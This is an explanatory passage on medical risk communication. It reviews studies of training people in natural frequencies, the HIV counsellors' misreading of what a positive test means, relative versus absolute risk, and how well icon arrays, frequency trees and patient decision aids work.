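A simpler alternative to training is to give people the counts in the first place. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, compared the two with 577 fifth-year medical students. The students attended a one-hour class on frequency trees and spent half of it in groups of four, calculating predictive values for real tests. They solved the same two non-medical problems before and after the class.

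One problem gave probabilities and asked for the chance that a poisonous mushroom in a forest is red. In the forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red, and 20% of the red ones and 5% of the others are poisonous. The answer is 50%, because out of 100 mushrooms, 4 of the 20 red ones and 4 of the 80 others are poisonous. The share of correct answers to this problem rose from 36% to 64%. The other problem gave counts of men and women in a town and its choir, and asked for the chance that a man sings in the choir. The share of correct answers to that problem rose from 68% to 89%.

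Students without training did about as well with counts as trained students did with probabilities, and students with both training and counts did best. Feufel and colleagues therefore want test manuals to give natural frequencies and medical schools to teach them. The exact figures deserve some caution because the choir problem may have been easier for reasons other than its format, and people might guess 50%. The study had no control group or later test, so the 89% measures only how students did at the end of a lesson.

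An experiment in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* had found a similar pattern with two harder problems. In one, a mammogram could also be unclear, and in the other, a woman had two different tests. The 78 participants first studied a sheet that explained only the simple problem, with one test and two possible results. Those who learned Bayes's rule solved the harder problems 18% and 22% of the time, and those who learned to translate probabilities into counts solved each 40% of the time. Participants whose sheet and problems both gave natural frequencies from the start solved them 73% and 81% of the time.

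People could evidently extend a small tree to a larger one. Adding a second test, which needs another layer, was easier for them than adding a third result to a layer they had already drawn. But they kept the instruction sheet while they worked, and the Hamburg trial shows how far scores can fall once people no longer have the instructions.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials that retested people differ in almost every respect that could matter. The four in the table illustrate the range.

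| Trial | Training | Format of test problems | Comparison group without training | Retest | Correct at retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | One-hour class | Probabilities | None | Two months | 47% counts, 16% formula |
| Steckelberg and colleagues | Written tutorial, session of about an hour | Frequencies | None | Four weeks | 26% tree, 31% table |
| Steib and colleagues | Computer course, 32 minutes | Probabilities | Yes | Eight weeks | 57% double tree, 33–38% other courses |
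| Pighin and colleagues | Six problems, some with hints | Natural frequencies | Practice only | 8–10 days | 54–67% |

Neither the length of the training nor the time since it ended can explain the pattern. The Hamburg students had a longer session than the students in Steib and colleagues' study and were retested sooner, but they did worse. The format of the problems should also have helped them.

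The kind of teaching is a more likely explanation. In Hamburg, students read a tutorial alone and heard the correct answers only at the end of the session. In the 2001 experiments, where frequency training lasted best, the program corrected each step, and Steib and colleagues' course included an exercise with individual feedback. The students also differed. Those in Hamburg had no statistical training, and some attended a nursing college or courses for working nurses, whereas the other two long trials taught university students of medicine or law. No trial varied the feedback while keeping the method and the students the same, so the teaching explanation remains a guess.

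The missing control groups add to the uncertainty, because without one nobody can tell how much of the 47% in Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage's class came from the lesson. Practice is unlikely to explain most of it, since the starting scores were very low, and it can't easily explain the gap between the two groups. Practice could account for much more in a trial with higher starting scores and repeated problems.

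The 15-week interval in Munich is longer than any in the table. Steib and colleagues call for a test about a year after the course, partly to see whether the probability tree and counts without a diagram would still work equally well. There is reason to expect a change, because most students in their study still drew the probability tree at eight weeks but it helped them little, so remembering it for longer may not help them much.

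The four trials also measured only answers to written problems. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, came somewhat closer to measuring decisions by asking 43 analysts to estimate the probability that a person belonged to a category and then to choose a category. After a short lesson with frequency trees, their estimates were closer to Bayes's rule, and they more often chose the category they had rated as more likely. They made these choices on paper, right after the lesson.

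*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation* describes a trial in which doctors read about a hypothetical patient with a positive test and chose whether to treat her, leave her untreated or order a brain biopsy. The trial compared ways of presenting the test's accuracy but did not train anyone.

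## Icon arrays and tree diagrams for patients

Few patients will take a course in natural frequencies. They get a leaflet or a few minutes with a doctor, so someone else has to turn the percentages into counts for them. *Calculated risks* (Gigerenzer, 2002), a book for general readers, describes what happens when nobody does this for patients.

Gigerenzer distinguishes four problems. Some people believe a result is certain when it isn't, which he calls the illusion of certainty, and they need to learn that errors happen. Others know there is a risk but not how large it is, and need to look it up. Some know the figures but state them in a way that listeners misunderstand, and some have the right figures but draw the wrong conclusion from them. For the last two problems, he recommends presenting the numbers more clearly, for example as natural frequencies.

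One of his cases is a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. A patient took this to mean that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of his sexual encounters, but the psychiatrist meant that three to five of every 10 patients would have a problem. The figure was correct, but the psychiatrist hadn't said what it was a percentage of.

A Bavarian interior minister noted that heroin addicts have usually tried marijuana, and concluded that most marijuana users will end up addicted to heroin. People who mistake a test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value make the same error. Gigerenzer illustrates the mistake with a small circle for heroin addicts and a large one for marijuana users. The overlap covers most of the small circle but only a little of the large one.

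### What HIV counsellors told a low-risk client

One chapter of the book is about HIV counselling. In *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert (1998) describe how one of them visited 20 public health centres in Germany as an ordinary client. He was 27, heterosexual and monogamous, and did not use drugs. The counsellors didn't know they were in a study. He asked each one how likely a man like him was to have the virus if he tested positive.

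By the estimates of the time, about 1 in 10,000 such men had the virus, and about 1 in 10,000 men without it would test positive. Out of 10,000 men, about two would test positive and one of them would have the virus, so a man who tested positive had about a 50% chance of being infected. Of the 18 counsellors who answered the question, ten told the client that infection would be absolutely certain, and five put the chance at 99.9% or higher.

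The counsellors made different mistakes. Thirteen of the 19 who discussed false positives denied that they occur, usually because laboratories repeat a positive test with a second method. Eight gave the same figure for the sensitivity and the predictive value. One physician put the prevalence at 0.1% and the sensitivity, specificity and predictive value all at 99.9%. With that prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, testing 1,000 men would produce one true positive and one false positive, so the predictive value would be 50%.

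That physician could have noticed the contradiction by counting men, but natural frequencies don't help someone who lacks one of the numbers. A counsellor who believes false positives never happen will count one infected man and nobody else, and arrive at 100% again. The 78 brochures Gigerenzer and colleagues collected from the centres didn't help either, because none gave the prevalence among people without risky behaviour.

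After the study, the researchers sent their results to every counselling centre in Germany, with guidelines on explaining the test. Prinz, Feufel and colleagues (2015), in *What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*, repeated the visits 16 years later at 32 randomly chosen centres. The tests had improved by then, and the team estimated that 25 of every 26 low-risk men with a positive result (96%) had the virus. Two counsellors refused to answer. Of the other 30, 18 said a positive result made infection certain, and only one gave a figure within two percentage points of 96%. Three used natural frequencies, one of them correctly.

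Written guidelines were evidently not enough, although many of the later counsellors may never have seen them. Calling a positive result "certain" had become a less serious mistake, however. By these estimates, one in two positive results among low-risk men was false in 1998, compared with one in 26 in the repeat.

The 96% is also uncertain because it is based on a false-positive rate of 0.0004%, the lowest of the published estimates, which range up to 1.5%. At the 0.01% rate used in 1998, the answer would still be about 50%. One counsellor in the repeat study told the client that low-risk people get as many false positives as true positives, which was the 1998 estimate.

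American counsellors did only a little better. Ellis and Brase (2015), in *Communicating HIV Results to Low-Risk Individuals*, interviewed counsellors on state and national hotlines. None gave an accurate risk of infection for a low-risk woman with a positive result, though they acknowledged false positives more often than the German counsellors had in 1998. In a second study, undergraduates read idealised counselling transcripts and worked out the risk themselves. Natural frequencies improved their answers slightly.

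### Relative and absolute risk

Percentages can also mislead when there is no test result to interpret. Gigerenzer's book also discusses breast-cancer screening, for which Hoffrage and colleagues give figures from the 1990s. Screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by 25% among women aged 50 to 74. About 4 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years without screening and about 3 with it, so screening saved 1 woman in 1,000.

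The 25% is a relative risk reduction, and the 1 in 1,000 is an absolute one. The relative figure leaves out how many women would have died without screening, so it would be the same if deaths fell from 400 in 1,000 to 300. The absolute figure draws attention to the 996 women who would not have died of breast cancer in those ten years even without screening. Screening can't prevent a breast cancer death among them in that time, but it can give them a false alarm or lead to treatment for a cancer that grows too slowly to harm them.

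### How an icon array works

An icon array shows everyone in the group, including the people to whom nothing happens. To present the screening figures, a designer could draw 1,000 symbols for women without screening and colour 4 of them, then draw another 1,000 for women with screening and colour 3. Readers can see that the difference is one woman and that most of the symbols are uncoloured. A bar chart with an axis that stops at 4 would make the same difference look large because it leaves out the other 996 women.

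This kind of array corrects the impression left by a relative figure. It does not address base-rate neglect, because it shows how often a treatment or screening programme helps, not what a test result means. To show what a positive result means, the array has to show whether each person is ill and whether they test positive.

Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021), in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, used 100 icons to represent 100 people. Each icon's background colour showed whether the person had an invented disease, and the icon's own colour showed the test result. Six people had the disease, and 4 of them tested positive, as did 16 of the 94 healthy people. To find the predictive value, the reader counts the 20 icons in the colour for a positive result, then counts the 4 of those with the disease background. The chance of having the disease after a positive result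 is therefore 4 in 20, or 20%.

A reader who looks only at the ill people will see 4 out of 6, which is the sensitivity. But the 16 false positives have the same colour as the 4 true positives, so they are hard to overlook. The picture therefore helps readers switch from the ill people to everyone who tested positive, the change of group that Johnson and Tubau blame for the difficulty of word problems.

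Icon arrays become impractical when a condition is rare. Showing the 1998 HIV figures takes 10,000 icons, which would fill a page even if each were only two millimetres wide. Prinz and colleagues had to imagine 250,000 men to get whole numbers from the newer figures, and an array of that many icons at the same size would be a metre square. A smaller array of 100 icons with one coloured would make the virus look 100 times as common as it is.

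A frequency tree can show a population of any size because it gives the counts as numerals. In one tree, 250,000 men split into 25 with the virus and 249,975 without it. All 25 test positive, and so does one of the others. A counsellor can also explain these counts aloud without a drawing. The disadvantage is that the true and false positives are on different branches, whereas in an icon array they share a colour.

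Whole numbers also require some rounding. The HIV test misses about 3 in 1,000 infected people, but the tree for 250,000 men shows no missed infections. A client who takes that zero literally will conclude that a negative result is certain to be correct, which is the kind of illusion Gigerenzer wanted to correct.

### How much pictures help

The best overall figures come from the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which Fenwick and colleagues summarise. *Effects of visualizing statistical information* describes an experiment in which students solved problems with or without a tree or a 2 × 2 table. The table below gives the share of correct answers in each.

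| Source | Format of the numbers | Without a picture | With a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDowell and Jacobs, average of many studies | Natural frequencies | 24% | 47% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average of many studies | Probabilities | 4% | 26% |
| *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, trees and 2 × 2 tables | Natural frequencies | 26% | 51% |
| *Effects of visualizing statistical information*, trees and 2 × 2 tables | Probabilities | 2% | 6% |

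In the meta-analysis, pictures raised the share of correct answers from 24% to 47% when the numbers were natural frequencies, so about half of people still failed. These averages cover many kinds of picture and don't isolate the effect of icon arrays. When the numbers are probabilities, the two sources disagree about the effect of pictures. One likely reason is that an icon array shows counts even when the text gives probabilities, so people can read the natural frequencies off the picture. They can't do this with a tree or table filled in with probabilities.

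Most of this research used students or online volunteers, but Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage tested 81 doctors and 81 patients in *Visual representation of statistical information improves diagnostic inferences* (2013). Participants judged the results of three medical tests, half using natural frequencies and half using probabilities. Half of all participants also received a visual aid, which made answers more accurate even for people who already had natural frequencies. Doctors did better than patients, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took numerical skill into account. This suggests that doctors did better because of their skill with numbers rather than their medical experience.

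Pictures may also save time. Cui, Lo and Liu (2023), in *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, describe an experiment in which physicians judged test results from text alone or with a tree diagram. The physicians answered faster with a diagram, and did best on a combined measure of speed and accuracy when the diagram showed counts.

Mosca and colleagues mention several other studies that compared various diagrams with plain text and found no significant improvement. Some of the results even suggest that putting a diagram next to a text full of numbers can make people do worse. Readers then have to match each part of the picture to a sentence, which many seem to find hard.

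### Which features of a picture matter

Cui and colleagues report that people solved many more problems with an icon array than with a unit square, and that Gary Brase found icon arrays better than Venn circles or no picture. Brase explains his result by the evolutionary account, since each icon stands for a separate person whom the reader can count.

In 2014, Sirota and other colleagues tested whether more lifelike icons help more, as they should if icons help by resembling real people. They varied how realistic the icons were and kept the type of diagram the same. Fenwick and colleagues report that realism made no detectable difference in either of two studies. In one study, the data were about 3 times as likely if realism had no effect as if it had one, which is weak evidence of no effect. In the other, they were about 13 times as likely, which is fairly strong evidence. Designers can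 apparently use plain dots or squares. These results don't refute Brase, because dots are also easy to count.

Letting readers manipulate the array does not seem to help either. In the first experiment by Mosca and colleagues, 472 American volunteers saw the array of 100 people described above. About half could use checkboxes to hide groups they didn't need, such as the people who tested negative. Of those with checkboxes, 53% answered correctly, compared with 57% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

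Only 43% of those who had the checkboxes used them. Of these people, 70% were right, compared with 40% of those who didn't use them. The checkboxes may not have caused this difference, because the people who used them may have been trying harder. A second experiment, with 1,980 new volunteers, tested five kinds of interaction, including labels that people could drag onto the picture and text that lit up the matching icons. None improved on the static array, and the text that lit up the icons made people with good spatial ability less accurate.

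In the second experiment, people did slightly better when the icons for ill and healthy people were in separate blocks than when they were scattered at random. Some designers scatter the icons to convey that nobody can predict who will fall ill, but this may make the groups harder to count.

The scores of over 50% in these experiments don't measure how much an icon array adds, because every group had one. The questions also made the task easier by asking first how many people would test positive and then how many of those would have the disease, so readers didn't have to work out which group to divide by. A designer could add the same two questions to a leaflet with or without a picture.

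### Readers who struggle with numbers

The evidence is mixed on whether pictures are most useful to people who are bad with numbers. Cui and colleagues describe a study in which icon arrays seemed to improve people's sense of a risk and their memory of it, but the benefit may have depended more on skill with numbers or graphs than on the picture. A possible reason is that people who are good with numbers count the icons, while others only look at them. In a large array, readers who don't count may come away with only an impression of "a few" or "quite a lot", which is too vague to tell a predictive value of 20% from one of 40%.

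An experiment with children gave a more hopeful result. Second and fourth graders worked on problems that combined natural frequencies with icon arrays. Fenwick and colleagues report that most of the fourth graders found the exact answer, as did most of the children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that affects arithmetic. People who are poor at arithmetic can therefore still solve such problems, at least when the groups are small enough to count. But patients glancing at a leaflet may be less willing to count than children who have been given a problem to solve.

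### Patient decision aids

Many patients who see an icon array see it in a patient decision aid. Cochrane's *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* describes these aids as pamphlets, videos or web-based tools that set out a decision and its options, and help people think about what matters most to them. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a set of quality criteria for these tools, recommend using graphs to present probabilities because people understand the numbers better that way. The recommendation therefore rests on comparisons of formats like those above.

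There is much more evidence on the tools themselves. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) updates a review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants, and 104 of the trials are new since the previous update in 2017, according to Jenkins in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*. People who received a decision aid knew more about their options and perceived the risks more accurately than people who received usual care. They also felt better informed, and consultations did not become much longer.

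These results provide little evidence about icon arrays. A decision aid also explains the condition, describes the options and asks patients about their values, and any of these could account for the gain in knowledge. The comparison also favors decision aids, since Cochrane counts general information, material on an unrelated topic and no intervention as usual care. Patients who have read about a treatment's side effects should know more about them than patients who have read nothing, whether or not they saw an icon array.

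Accurate risk perception is also a different skill from interpreting a test. The most common subjects in the review were treatments for heart and circulatory disease (22 trials), screening for bowel cancer (17) and screening for prostate cancer (15). A patient choosing a heart drug needs to know how many people it helps and harms. They can get those risks exactly right and still believe that a positive result from a test with 80% sensitivity means an 80% chance of disease.

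To isolate the effect of an icon array, researchers would have to give two groups the same decision aid, one with the array and the other with the same counts in words. Retesting both groups some weeks later would show whether the array also helps people remember. Memory may matter less here than in training, because patients can keep the leaflet and reread it. But the leaflet covers only one test or treatment, so a patient who later gets a different test, with its accuracy given in percentages, will have to work out the counts alone.
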